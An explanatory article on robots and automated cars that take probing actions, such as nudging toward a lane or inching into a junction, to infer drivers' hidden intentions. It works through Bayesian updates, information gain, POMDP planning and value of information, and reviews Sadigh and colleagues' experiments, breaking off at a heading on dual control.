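# Robots that act to draw out revealing human responses and so infer intent

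## Learning about a person by acting and watching the response

A driver on a motorway wants to move into the next lane, where another car is travelling slightly behind. The gap is big enough only if the other driver slows down. Not all drivers make room, and the other car's steady speed gives little sign of whether this one will. The first driver can wait for a better clue, or can drift a little toward the lane line and see how the other driver responds.

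Robots that work near people have to infer what those people intend. *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants* (Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer, 2017) describes this problem for automated cars. Their sensors measure the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles well, but the drivers' intentions and aggressiveness have to be inferred indirectly. In most early work on such inference, the machine watched and estimated. *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) proposed that the machine should also act, and had an automated car nudge into a neighbour's lane to find out whether the driver was paying attention.

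Here, a robot is any machine that acts on its own near people, including automated cars. A hidden state is something about a person, such as a goal, attention or driving style, that affects their behaviour but that the robot cannot observe directly. The robot's belief is the set of probabilities it currently assigns to the possible hidden states. A probe is a physical action that the robot chooses at least partly because people with different hidden states would respond to it differently. Passive estimation means updating the belief from whatever the person happens to do, without acting to draw out a response.

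Passive estimation often works well. Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016), in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, had people on the web steer an avatar around tasks shared with a virtual robot. One version of the robot guessed the person's next task from the direction of motion and re-planned before the person got there. Others re-planned only on arrival, or hardly at all. Teams with the guessing robot finished sooner, and people preferred working with it, even though some of its guesses were wrong. Watching is enough when someone heads for a particular spot, because each step reveals more of their goal.

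A robot cannot tell different people apart by watching them when they behave alike. *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Hsu and Lee, 2018) describes a lane change in which an aggressive driver and a conservative one both hold their speed for as long as the robot car waits, so the robot learns nothing by waiting. Once it starts to move over, the conservative driver slows and the aggressive one may accelerate.

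### From a response to a belief

The belief changes by Bayes' rule. Write b(h) for the robot's current probability that the hidden state is h, a for the action the robot takes, and r for the person's response. The new belief is

b′(h) = b(h) · P(r | a, h) / Σₖ b(k) · P(r | a, k)

where P(r | a, h) is the probability that a person with hidden state h responds with r when the robot does a. The sum underneath runs over all the hidden states and makes the new probabilities add up to one. With two hidden states the rule is easier to use in odds: the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the two likelihoods. If both kinds of driver are equally likely to respond in a given way, the ratio is one and the response is worthless as evidence.

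The likelihood of a driver's response depends on both the kind of driver and the robot's own action, a. The robot controls only a, but it can use a to probe because some actions make the likelihoods differ more between kinds of driver than other actions do.

When the hidden state is continuous, such as the gap a driver likes to keep, Sunberg and colleagues store the belief as a large set of weighted guesses, called particles. They use each guess to predict how the other car will move next, then give more weight to guesses whose predictions are close to what the car does.

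This form of the rule also treats the hidden state as constant. Sadigh and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both assume that a driver keeps the same style throughout an encounter, which is probably fair for a lane change that takes a few seconds but a less safe assumption for longer tasks. *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) deals with people who switch goals partway through a task they share with a robot. The evidence the robot has gathered for the old goal then misleads it about the new one.

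### The noisily rational model

Bayes' rule needs the likelihoods, and somebody has to supply them. One way is to collect data. Chen and colleagues had ten licensed drivers each complete a set of simulated driving tasks eight times as an aggressive driver and eight times as a conservative one, then fitted a separate predictive model to each style. The more common way is to assume that people roughly pursue their own interests. In the noisily rational model, a person takes an action with a probability that rises exponentially with its value to them:

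P(u | h) = exp(β · Vₕ(u)) / Σᵤ′ exp(β · Vₕ(u′))

Here u is one of the actions open to the person, Vₕ(u) is its value to someone whose hidden state is h, and the sum covers every available action. The number β measures how reliably people pick the better option. Liu and colleagues explain that a person with β = 0 picks at random, and that as β grows the person almost always picks the best action. With only two options, the odds of one over the other are exp(β · ΔV), where ΔV is the difference in value, so each extra unit of advantage multiplies the odds by the same factor. The values usually come from inverse reinforcement learning, in which software searches for a reward function that would make a person's recorded behaviour close to optimal.

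*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) traces the formula to Luce's choice axiom in mathematical psychology, which describes choices among clearly different options. Movements, however, can differ only slightly from one another. Bobu and colleagues showed one group of web participants two equally good routes around an obstacle, and 47.5% chose the left one. A second group saw the same picture with two near-copies of the right-hand route added. The standard model predicted that the share going left would drop to 23%, because it counted the three similar routes as separate options, but 41% went left. A robot that listed five slightly different ways for a driver to brake and only one way to keep going would likewise overestimate how often drivers brake.

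A second weakness is that the model treats each departure from the best action as an independent random error, whereas real people tend to err in the same direction repeatedly. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) assigns probabilities to whole ways of behaving instead of single choices, so that a person's first few actions help to predict the later ones. This method predicted real people's behavior far more accurately than the standard model did. If a robot probes an attentive driver who is slow on the pedals three times, the standard model counts the three slow responses as independent pieces of evidence that the driver is inattentive.

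### The yielding driver in numbers

To compare actions by how much they teach, the robot needs a measure of uncertainty. The usual one is entropy. For a belief that puts probability p on one of two hidden states, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

Entropy measures how uncertain the robot is about a person's intent. If there are two possible intents and the robot gives one of them probability p, entropy is 1 bit when p is 0.5, about 0.72 bit when p is 0.8 or 0.2, and zero when the robot is certain. Information gain is the expected fall in entropy after an observation. The robot must calculate this before acting, so it averages the fall over the possible responses, weighting each by its probability.

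Suppose each driver is either a yielder or a non-yielder, and the robot starts with a belief of 0.5 that the driver alongside it is a yielder. If the robot just drives on, a yielder slows with probability 0.3 and a non-yielder with probability 0.2. If the robot drifts toward the lane line, a yielder slows with probability 0.8 and a non-yielder still with probability 0.2.

For driving on, the overall chance that the driver eases off is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.25. The belief becomes 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.6 if the driver eases off, and 0.35 / 0.75, or about 0.47, otherwise. For the drift, the chance that the driver slows is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The belief becomes 0.8 if the driver slows and 0.2 otherwise.

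| Robot's action | Driver's response | Chance of that response | Belief in a yielder afterwards | Entropy left (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives on | Eases off | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.971 |
| Drives on | Keeps speed | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.997 |
| Drifts toward the line | Slows | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.722 |
| Drifts toward the line | Keeps speed | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.722 |

The expected entropy after driving on is 0.25 × 0.971 + 0.75 × 0.997, about 0.99 bit, so the information gain is about 0.01 bit. After the drift, the expected entropy is 0.72 bit, so one small movement of the steering wheel gains about 0.28 bit, nearly thirty times as much. If each moment of ordinary driving counted as a new, independent observation, the robot would have to watch a true yielder for about fifty moments, on average, before its belief reached the 0.8 that a single drift can produce.

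The drift is informative because it changes the preference of only one kind of driver. In the noisily rational model with β = 1, a driver who slows with probability 0.2 values slowing about 1.4 units less than keeping speed. For the driver who does not yield, this difference is the same whether or not the robot drifts. For the yielder, the drift changes it from about 0.85 units against slowing to 1.4 units in favour. An emergency swerve would make nearly everybody brake, so the robot would learn very little.

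The gain depends strongly on β. If β doubles while the values for the drift stay the same, each kind of driver behaves in character 94% of the time and the gain rises to 0.68 bit. Halving β instead lowers the gain to 0.08 bit. A robot that assumes β = 2 when people's real β is 1 will raise its belief to 0.94 after seeing a driver slow down, although the evidence supports only 0.8.

Information gain is an average over possible responses, so a single response can leave the robot less certain than before. Suppose the driver slowed after the first drift, the robot's belief that the driver is a yielder is now 0.8, and the robot drifts again. If the driver keeps speed this time, the belief drops back to 0.5. The expected information gain from the second drift is about 0.18 bit, less than from the first, because the robot has less left to learn. Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Improving Automated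 Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, distinguish uncertainty that learning can reduce from uncertainty that no knowledge can reduce. The robot can learn whether the driver is a yielder, but it can't learn in advance whether a known yielder will slow on a particular occasion, and the odds of that remain four to one. These figures don't include the drawbacks of drifting, so an informative action can still be a bad one.

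### Planning with a belief, and why it is hard

Scoring one action by its information gain takes a few lines of arithmetic, but a robot on the road has to choose a long sequence of actions, each of which changes both the traffic and the robot's information. The standard description of this problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A POMDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action turns one state into another, a reward for each step, a set of observations, the probability of each observation in each state, a starting belief, and a time horizon or a discount on later rewards.

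In the version that Sunberg and Kochenderfer study, an automated car has to get from the rightmost to the leftmost lane of a four-lane freeway within a set distance. The state contains the position and velocity of every car and a set of behaviour parameters for every other driver. The automated car observes the positions and velocities exactly but does not observe the parameters. It earns reward for reaching the leftmost lane in time and loses reward for unsafe manoeuvres.

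A robot that solved its POMDP exactly would need no special instruction to probe. The value of an action would include the better decisions that its results make possible later, so the robot would probe when that improved its expected results and otherwise leave people alone. But nobody can solve such problems exactly at realistic sizes, and *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) explains why. When the robot can see the full state, the best action depends only on the present state and the time, and planning is quick. When part of the state is hidden, the best action may depend on everything that has happened so far, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially, which researchers call the curse of history. With three manoeuvres and two possible responses at each step, ten steps allow about 60 million histories.

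The robot can replace the history with its belief, which summarizes everything relevant in it. But beliefs form a continuous space, and the size of a grid fine enough to cover that space grows exponentially with the number of states, a problem called the curse of dimensionality. The problem is minor for one driver of two possible types, since the belief about the driver is a single number. Ten such drivers have 1,024 possible combinations of types, so the robot needs 1,023 numbers to represent its belief unless it can treat the drivers as independent.

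These difficulties are inherent in the problem. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, summarise the known results that finite-horizon POMDPs are PSPACE-complete and that the discounted problem with no time limit is undecidable. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no limit on time, and computer scientists expect them to need exponential time. "Undecidable" means that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

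Engineers therefore use approximate solutions. According to *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics* (2021), the breakthrough was a solver that samples beliefs reachable from a known starting point. It found good policies for a problem with 870 states when most test problems had fewer than 30. Assuming that the hidden state never changes helps much more. Chen, Frazzoli and colleagues (2016), in *POMDP-lite for Robust Robot Planning under Uncertainty*, showed that a problem with a constant hidden state is equivalent to a set of fully visible problems, one for each possible value of the hidden state. Their algorithm handled models with up to 10²⁰ states.

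Dobson and colleagues have since proved that approximate planning takes only slightly more than polynomial time if some decoder can identify the true state from a single observation with at least a fixed probability. A problem with one driver, who could be either of two types, meets this condition if the robot sees the physical state exactly, because a coin toss gets the type right half the time. With ten such drivers, coin tosses get all the types right only about once in a thousand tries, and the guarantee becomes too weak to be useful.

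Driving adds a complication because positions and steering angles are continuous, and to predict the result of an action the robot must first work out how the person would re-plan in response. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, gives this as the reason for setting the full POMDP aside and adding information gain to the robot's ordinary objective as a separate term. Older planners used only the current estimate of the hidden state, so they did no probing.

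### Pushing, showing and asking

Three other kinds of robot action look a lot like a probe, and Dragan's framework separates them by what the robot is trying to change.

A robot may act to change what a person does rather than to learn about them. At a four-way stop, Dragan's simulated car sometimes did better if the human driver went first, and it began to back up, which made it safer for the human to go. The planner took the driver's preferences as known, so there was nothing to learn about them. Similarly, if a robot is already certain that the driver alongside will yield, drifting toward the lane line may still open the gap, but the drift has zero information gain and is no longer a probe.

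The robot may instead want to change what the person believes about the robot. A robot arm reaching for one of two bottles can swing wide to the right so that a watcher sees sooner which bottle it is reaching for. The same Bayesian arithmetic applies, but now the watcher updates a belief about the robot's goal, and the robot picks the motion that leads the watcher to assign the highest probability to the true goal.

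A robot can ask a spoken question for the same reason it makes a probing movement, to reduce its uncertainty about the person, and it can use information gain to choose between questions as well as between movements. *Active Inference for Interaction-Mediated Control of a High-Dimensional Robotic Arm* (2026) does this for a user who privately has two of four targets in mind. The six possible pairs amount to 2.6 bits of uncertainty, and a two-valued reply supplies at most one bit, so at least three queries are needed to be sure of identifying the pair. Questions and probes draw different kinds of response. A person who answers a question knows that someone has asked and can explain, refuse or mislead, while a driver who reacts to a drifting car is mostly just driving. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026)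 point out that speech is not always possible and that repeated follow-up questions burden the person. A robot car on a motorway, for example, cannot talk to the driver beside it.

A single movement can probe other drivers, display intent and push them to respond. In a 2009 test, a Google self-driving car got stuck at a four-way stop because it kept waiting for the other drivers to stop completely, which they never did. Autoblog (2015) noted that human drivers tend to inch forward as a probe, to find out what the others will do. ABA Journal's *How will driverless vehicles resolve right-of-way issues?* reported that Google was working on having its cars do the same and then look for signs of an opening. Fortune (2015) described the slow creep as a way of displaying intent, by telling other drivers what the car is going to do. A firm enough creep also pushes the others to hold back. The taxonomy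 of road behaviour in *Defining interactions* (Markkula, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) allows for this overlap. Under its definitions, a single advance into a junction can move the car, signal where it is going, request that others move in some way, and give a better view of the traffic.

A robot car that inches forward is probing other drivers only if it uses their response. If it would go at the same moment whatever they did, it has shown its intent and perhaps cleared its path, but it has not probed anyone. The other drivers cannot tell the difference. They may hold back because they tend to yield, or because the car looks as if it will go regardless. A robot that attributes all of their caution to their character will overestimate how willing they are to yield.

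## The car that nudges into a lane: maximizing information gain

The planner that Sadigh and colleagues built predicts how each kind of driver would respond to any movement of the robot car, and it searches for movements that would draw different responses from different kinds of driver. That search produced nudging into a lane and inching into a junction, though the planner has no rule for either. The hidden state in their experiments is whether the other driver is attentive or distracted.

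The model of how drivers respond comes from a companion paper, *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016), in which a robot car influences drivers whose preferences it already knows. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) combined the two papers and added experiments.

### Modelling an attentive and a distracted driver

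The planner represents each kind of driver by a reward function, a weighted sum of driving features. Some features reward staying on the road and near the middle of the lane. Others discourage hard steering and acceleration, or reward progress at a suitable speed. The most important feature for probing penalizes being close to another car, and this penalty fades smoothly with distance.

To set the weights, Sadigh and colleagues recorded a person driving in a simulator among automated cars that followed fixed routes. They applied inverse reinforcement learning to this recording to get the weights for one generic driver. They made the two types by hand, without data from distracted people, and gave the distracted driver a lower weight on avoiding collisions.

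The hand-adjusted model treats a distracted driver as someone who cares less about collisions, although distracted people usually care as much as anyone and just haven't seen the other car. For a gentle nudge, the two descriptions give similar predictions because the driver keeps going either way. The predictions differ when a driver looks up from a phone late and brakes hard. The model predicts weak braking from a distracted driver, so a late, hard stop could make this driver seem attentive.

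The planner also uses only two driver types, though people can differ in every weight. Dragan explains that the team grouped drivers into a small set of styles because a belief over all possible weights would have too many dimensions. The planner can only choose among these styles, so it cannot detect that a driver fits none of them.

### Predicting the response to a plan

Given a reward function, the planner predicts a response by working out what would be best for that driver. Write u_R for the robot car's planned controls over the next N time steps, u_H for the other driver's controls, and x₀ for the present positions, headings and speeds of both cars. The predicted response of a driver of type h is

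u_H*(h, u_R) = the u_H that maximizes R_H(x₀, u_R, u_H; h)

where R_H is that driver's total reward over the N steps. The calculation assumes that the driver knows the robot car's plan in advance. That is unrealistic for a long plan but tolerable for a short one, since a driver can see a steady drift and guess where it will lead in the next moment.

The model also assumes that the driver takes the robot car's plan as given and chooses the best response to it. In a full game, each side would try to influence the other. Dragan gives three reasons for avoiding the game: it takes too long to solve, it can have many equilibria with no way to know which one the person has in mind, and people don't reason like that in everyday tasks. Because of this simplification, the model leaves out a driver who speeds up to make the robot car back down.

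### Choosing the most informative plan

With a predicted response for each type, the planner can score a candidate plan. It supposes that the driver is attentive, works out the attentive response, and calculates what its belief would be after seeing that response. It does the same for a distracted driver. It then averages the fall in entropy over the two types, weighting each by its current probability:

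expected gain = Σₕ b₀(h) · [H(b₀) − H(b_N given the response of type h)]

Here b₀ is the belief now and b_N is the belief at the end of the plan. Sadigh and colleagues define the reward at each step as the fall in entropy during that step. When the planner adds up these rewards, the intermediate entropies cancel, leaving only those of b₀ and b_N. The car therefore gets no extra reward for learning early, even though learning early would leave it more time to act.

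The average covers the types of driver but leaves out the randomness in how each type behaves. The planner updates its belief using the noisily rational model, but it plans as if each driver will give exactly the best response. This can make a probe look better than it is. In the earlier example of the yielding driver, once the robot's belief had reached 0.8, a second drift would gain 0.18 bit on average. A planner that assumed yielders always slow and non-yielders never do would calculate an expected gain of 0.26 bit.

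A car that maximized information gain alone would have no reason to avoid a crash. The reward that the planner actually uses at each step is

H(b_t) − H(b_{t+1}) + λ · r_goal

where r_goal is the reward for the driving task, including collision avoidance, and λ is a fixed weight. A larger λ makes the car more cautious. In the version that Dragan describes, the weight multiplies the information gain instead, so a larger value there makes the car probe more.

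The weight λ sets how many bits of information one unit of task reward is worth. In the yielding example, the first drift gains about 0.27 bit more than driving on. Suppose each drift lowers the task reward by 0.2 units and the car compares one move at a time. With λ = 1, the car drifts once and then stops, because another drift would gain only 0.18 bit more. With λ = 2, the loss counts as 0.4 bit and the car never drifts. With λ = 0.5, the loss counts as 0.1 bit and the car drifts at least twice.

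The traffic and the driver are the same for all three cars. Sadigh and colleagues chose λ by experiment and mention that methods exist for adapting it over time. Hu and Fisac (2022), in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, warn that tuning such a weight may give inconsistent performance. They propose a form of dual control that seeks information only as far as it improves the car's expected results.

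At every time step, the car plans N steps ahead, acts, observes what the other driver does, updates its belief and plans again, a method called model predictive control. Each response therefore affects the car's next movement. If a driver ignores the start of a nudge, the car can abandon the rest of it.

### How the search uses the driver's response

Steering and acceleration are continuous, so the planner can't list every plan and score it. Instead, it starts from some plan and improves it by following a gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change in the controls raises the score fastest. Changing the robot car's controls affects the score both directly and by changing what the other driver does. The planner must account for the second effect to discover probes, but the other driver's predicted response is itself the result of an optimization and has no simple formula.

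Sadigh and colleagues get around this with implicit differentiation. At the driver's best response, a small change in the driver's own controls neither raises nor lowers the driver's reward, so the slope ∂R_H/∂u_H is zero. After the robot car changes its plan slightly, the driver finds a new best response, and the slope there must again be zero. This condition determines how far the response moves:

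∂u_H*/∂u_R = −[∂²R_H/∂u_H²]⁻¹ · ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R

The part in square brackets measures how quickly the driver's reward falls on either side of the best action. A driver who strongly prefers one speed has a large value there and is hard to influence. The last factor measures how strongly the robot car's action changes what the driver wants to do.

A made-up case with one control each shows what the formula does. A driver likes to travel at 30 metres per second, and a robot car drifts d metres toward the driver's lane. Let the driver's reward for travelling at speed v be

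R_H = −(v − 30)²/2 − w · d · v

where w is larger for drivers who pay more attention to the drift. Setting the slope to zero gives a best speed of 30 − w · d, so each metre of drift lowers the driver's speed by w metres per second. The general formula gives the same answer. If w is 5 for an attentive driver and 1 for a distracted one, a drift of half a metre slows the attentive driver to 27.5 metres per second and the distracted one to 29.5.

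Under the noisily rational model with β = 1, actual speeds would scatter around these predicted speeds with a standard deviation of 1 metre per second. A quarter-metre drift separates the two predictions by 1 metre per second. If the driver then slows exactly as predicted for an attentive driver, the car's estimate of the probability that the driver is attentive rises from 0.5 to 0.62. A half-metre drift separates the predictions by 2 metres per second, and slowing as predicted for an attentive driver raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.88. A car following the gradient therefore moves further toward the lane line, until the weighted penalty for coming too close outweighs the extra information.

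The method depends on the response changing smoothly. A driver who can avoid the robot car either by braking or by accelerating past it may switch from one to the other after a tiny change in the drift, and the gradient does not predict the switch. Following a gradient can also lead the planner to a plan that is better than similar plans but worse than a very different one. Dragan lists such poor local solutions among the difficulties of real-time planning.

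### Nudging, braking and inching forward

Sadigh and colleagues tested the planner in three simulated situations, each time comparing it with a car that only tried to avoid collisions and relied on passive estimation.

| Situation | Passive car | Probing car | Expected response if attentive | Expected response if distracted | What the probing car did with distracted people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
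| Neighbouring lanes on a highway | Stays in its lane | Nudges into the person's lane | Slows down, or speeds up to get clear | Keeps speed and comes closer | Moved back into its own lane |
| Same lane, robot car in front | Drives straight on | Brakes | Slows down and keeps a safe distance | Has trouble keeping a safe distance | Braked less |
| Intersection | Stays where it is | Inches forward | Slows down | Does not slow down | Stopped, then backed up to make room |

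The first runs used simulated drivers who behaved exactly as the reward functions predicted. The probing car ended with the more accurate belief in every situation, while the passive car sometimes mistook a distracted driver for an attentive one or vice versa. These runs show that the search finds informative movements when the model of the driver is right, but they don't test whether real people behave like the model.

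The car backs off without a separate rule. As the estimated probability that the other driver is distracted rises, the planner stops predicting that the driver will make room, so continuing the nudge carries a higher predicted risk of collision. The remaining uncertainty also shrinks, so continuing would yield less information.

This protection comes only after the driver has begun to respond. When the robot car starts to brake, it doesn't yet know whether the person behind is looking at the road, and the probe is most dangerous for the distracted drivers it is meant to detect. Collision avoidance is also only one term in a sum, so a large enough gain in information can outweigh it. Chinchali, Livingston and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-objective optimal control for proactive decision making with temporal logic models*, criticize the scheme for choosing probes without safety constraints.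 The team that designed the scheme also found that, despite the task reward, the robot car sometimes came dangerously close to the human's car or even collided with it.

### The experiment with eight drivers

To test whether real people respond as the model predicts, Sadigh and colleagues recruited eight licensed drivers, six men and two women aged 21 to 26, each with at least two years of experience. The participants drove in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The researchers asked them to watch the road and avoid collisions during the attentive drives, and to play a game on a mobile phone during the distracted ones. Each participant met both the probing car and the passive car in both states, and the researchers varied the order of the four conditions between participants.

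The outcome was the probability that the robot car assigned, during the drive, to the human driver being attentive. It averaged 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. These averages pool the probing and passive cars, so they show that the estimates tracked the drivers' real state, but not that probing helped. The averages would be the same if the passive car had stayed at 0.50 for everybody while the probing car reached 0.82 and 0.18, or if both cars had reached 0.66 and 0.34 and probing had made no difference.

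The evidence for probing is a significant interaction between the type of car and the state of the driver, meaning that the gap between attentive and distracted drivers depended on which car they met. In follow-up comparisons, the probing car assigned a higher probability of "attentive" to attentive drivers and a lower one to distracted drivers than the passive car did, as predicted. The paper plots the beliefs in each condition over time but doesn't give their averages, so the size of the advantage isn't clear from the text.

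The recorded movements fit this explanation. Attentive drivers left more space than distracted drivers did when the robot car nudged in or braked in front of them. At the intersection, attentive drivers tended to slow down and let the robot car go. When the robot car was passive, attentive and distracted people drove much more alike.

### How much the result supports

The reported statistics make the result look more certain than a study of eight people can justify. The F value for the interaction, which compares the size of the effect with the random variation around it, was 1,444.8. If each person had contributed a single score for the effect, the average effect would have to be more than 13 times its standard deviation across people, and human behaviour is hardly ever that uniform. The analysis probably counted many moments from each drive as separate observations, since the researchers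 measured the belief throughout the drive and entered time as a variable. These observations are far from independent, because the car uses Bayes' rule to compute each belief from the one before.

A study of eight people can still show the direction of an effect if all eight results point the same way. If probing made no difference, the chance of the probing car producing better estimates for all eight would be 1 in 256. Sadigh and colleagues do not report how many of the eight had better estimates with the probing car. The recorded movements were widely separated, so probing probably improved the estimates for most of them, but the study does not reliably show how large the improvement would be for drivers in general, and its oldest participant was 26.

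Because the researchers assigned people to be attentive or distracted, they knew who was which and could score the robot's belief against that. The assignment also made the problem easier, since the phone game and the instruction to avoid collisions produced two clear-cut groups that matched the planner's two types. On a real road, people glance at a screen for a second, daydream, or watch the road while talking, and many would fall somewhere between the two types.

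The experiment also did not test whether a driver is willing to yield, which a car trying to change lanes has to infer. An attentive driver who sees the nudge and refuses to give way may keep a steady speed, just as a distracted driver would. The planner would then tend to class the stubborn driver as distracted. This mistake may be harmless for the immediate decision, since the car should stay out of the lane either way. It matters more if the car then predicts what the driver will do next, because a distracted driver is probably more likely than a stubborn one to wander out of the lane.

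The comparison also favoured the probing car because the passive car only had to avoid collisions. It stayed in its lane or sat at the intersection, where it could see few useful responses. An ordinary car trying to merge would eventually move toward the gap and learn from the response without planning to. The experiment did not test a car that always makes the same small nudge. It therefore supports the claim that nudging reveals more than staying put, but does not show how much of the benefit comes from maximizing information gain.

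A more accurate belief is useful only if it helps the car drive better. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the hidden state is not the end goal, and they do not claim that their method solves the full planning problem better. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* analyses the robot car's actual reward and reports that active information gathering improves efficiency as well as estimation.

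In the journal version, the robot car also estimates what a driver wants to do, such as whether a neighbour intends to merge. To find out, it can slow down and shift away to make room, and a driver who wants the lane starts to move over. In the team's simulation, the other driver finished the merge sooner, although the robot car had no incentive to help. So maximizing information gain does not always lead the car to crowd people, and its choice of probe depends on what it is trying to learn.

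Sadigh and colleagues name several other limits. A reward function for each hidden state may be hard to obtain and may be wrong, and the optimization did not quite run in real time. A probe might also change the hidden state, for example by making a defensive driver more aggressive. Researchers have continued to develop the approach. *Active Probing with Multimodal Predictions for Motion Planning* (2025), for example, combines probing with predictions that allow for several possible movements by each nearby vehicle.

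Sadigh and colleagues used the eight drivers' reactions only as evidence about their attention. They did not test whether people would accept a car that brakes in front of them or edges into their lane to see how they respond, but they caution that people may not always react positively.

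## Deciding whether a probe is worth making: value of information and dual control

A planner that maximizes information gain treats every bit as equally useful, but a bit helps the robot only if it can lead to a better decision. Drifting toward the lane line beside the yielding driver gains 0.28 bit on average. Whether the drift is worth making depends on what the robot can do next and the downsides of each option.

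### Adding costs to the yielding-driver example

Suppose the robot incurs no penalty for merging beside a driver who would yield, but a penalty of 10 units beside one who wouldn't, because it then has to brake hard and pull back. Waiting for a later gap carries a penalty of 3 units with either driver. If the robot assigns a probability of 0.5 to the driver yielding, merging has an expected penalty of 5 units, so the robot waits.

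If the robot drifts first, the driver slows half the time. The belief is then 0.8, merging costs 2 units on average, and the robot merges. The other half of the time the driver keeps speed, the belief falls to 0.2, and the robot waits at a cost of 3. The expected cost with the drift is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5, so the drift saves 0.5 units. This saving is the value of information, the expected improvement in the outcome of a decision from making an observation first:

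VOI(a) = min_d Σₕ b(h) · C(d, h) − Σᵣ P(r | a) · min_d Σₕ bᵣ(h) · C(d, h)

Here d is a decision such as merging or waiting, C(d, h) is the cost of that decision when the other driver is of type h, and bᵣ is the robot's belief after response r. The robot decides before seeing the response in the first term and after seeing it in the second.

If the penalty for waiting is only 1 unit, the robot should merge only when its belief is above 0.9. One drift can raise that belief to at most 0.8, so the robot will wait however the driver responds, and the same 0.28 bit of information has no value.

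| Cost of waiting | Best choice without the drift | Expected cost without the drift | Expected cost with the drift | Value of the drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wait | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Wait | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | Either | 5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 7 | Merge | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | Merge | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The drift is most valuable when merging and waiting look equally good, and has no value when one is so much better that neither response would change the robot's decision. Driving on and watching for a moment gains about 0.01 bit and moves the robot's belief to 0.6 or 0.47. With a penalty of 3 for waiting, merging makes sense only above 0.7, so watching has no value because the robot would not merge at either belief.

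Value and information gain can even rank two probes in opposite orders. Suppose waiting again has a cost of 3 and the driver slowed after the first drift. A second drift would gain only 0.18 bit, less than the first, but would cut the expected cost from 2 to 1.36. That saving of 0.64 is larger than the first drift's 0.5, because the robot is now about to merge and a mistake would have a high cost.

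These figures leave out the time the robot loses and the risk it takes by drifting. If those amount to 0.6 units, a single drift is worth making only in the middle row of the table. Neither the figures nor the 0.6 units include any burden on the other driver.

Setting aside any loss from the probe itself, information can't have negative value to a robot whose model of people is right, since the robot can always ignore what it sees. With a wrong model, a probe can do harm. Suppose the robot assumes β = 2 when people's real β is 1, and waiting carries a loss of 1 unit. When the driver slows, the robot's belief jumps to 0.94 and it merges, expecting to lose about 0.6 units. The evidence supports a belief of only 0.8, so merging really loses 2 units on average. Averaged over both of the driver's possible responses, the robot loses 1.5 units, compared with 1 if it had never drifted.

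### What it would be worth to know every driver

A robot that knew the driver's type for certain would merge beside yielders and wait beside other drivers. If the penalty for waiting is 3 units, its average penalty would be 1.5 units instead of 3. Certainty is therefore worth 1.5 units, which is the most that any probe or question about the driver's type can be worth.

Sunberg and colleagues estimated the same ceiling for an automated car crossing a simulated four-lane freeway. They compared a planner that was given every driver's exact traits, such as desired speed, preferred gap and politeness, with one that treated all drivers as average. The difference between the planners' results is roughly the most a car could gain by learning about the drivers, whether it watched or probed. The figure is inexact because both planners used an approximate search.

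The researchers measured how long the car took to reach the left lane and how often any car, automated or not, braked hard on the way. A planner can reach the lane sooner by accepting more hard braking, so they compared times at equal braking rates and braking rates at equal times. When drivers' traits were independent of one another and the planners averaged 0.5 hard brakes per run, the planner with perfect knowledge reached the lane 9.0 seconds sooner, cutting the time by half. When the planners averaged 10 seconds, there were 0.40 fewer hard brakes per run with perfect knowledge, also a reduction of half.

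Planners that had to infer the traits while driving closed some or all of this gap, depending on how the traits were correlated. The simulated drivers spent most of their time near their desired speed, so that trait was easy to estimate, but the traits that govern a reaction to the automated car were much harder to measure. When one underlying level of aggressiveness determined every trait, the planners could infer the others from desired speed, and they matched the planner that knew all the traits. With independent traits, a planner that considered its whole belief about them closed about half of the gap, and one that acted on the most likely traits did little better than the planner that assumed average drivers.

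A probe is therefore most useful when a driver's reactions are hard to predict from their visible habits, since otherwise watching already captures most of the value. But the comparison does not show how much of the remaining half probing could recover, because the planners could learn in any way and nobody measured how much of their learning came from deliberate probes.

The follow-up by Sunberg and Kochenderfer explains why some planners never act just to gain information. One popular shortcut, QMDP, averages over the current belief but assumes that the hidden state will become fully visible after the next step. In the yielding-driver example, it would predict that the robot will learn the driver's type whether it drifts or drives on. If drifting has any drawback, a QMDP robot drives on, learns almost nothing, and makes the same mistake a moment later.

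In their lane-changing task, this flaw left QMDP clearly behind the full planner when drivers' traits were independent, but the two performed almost equally well when traits were closely correlated. Sunberg and Kochenderfer explain that the car could reach its goal without sacrificing performance to gather information. This is evidence against probing routinely, at least on a freeway where ordinary manoeuvres already provoke some response. However, the simulated drivers followed simple traffic-flow models that ruled out crashes.

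They also found that underestimating how much drivers vary reduced a planner's performance a good deal, while overestimating it hardly reduced performance. A robot that starts out overconfident about people will also undervalue probing them, because its model leaves little uncertainty for a probe to reduce.

### Dual control and the dual effect

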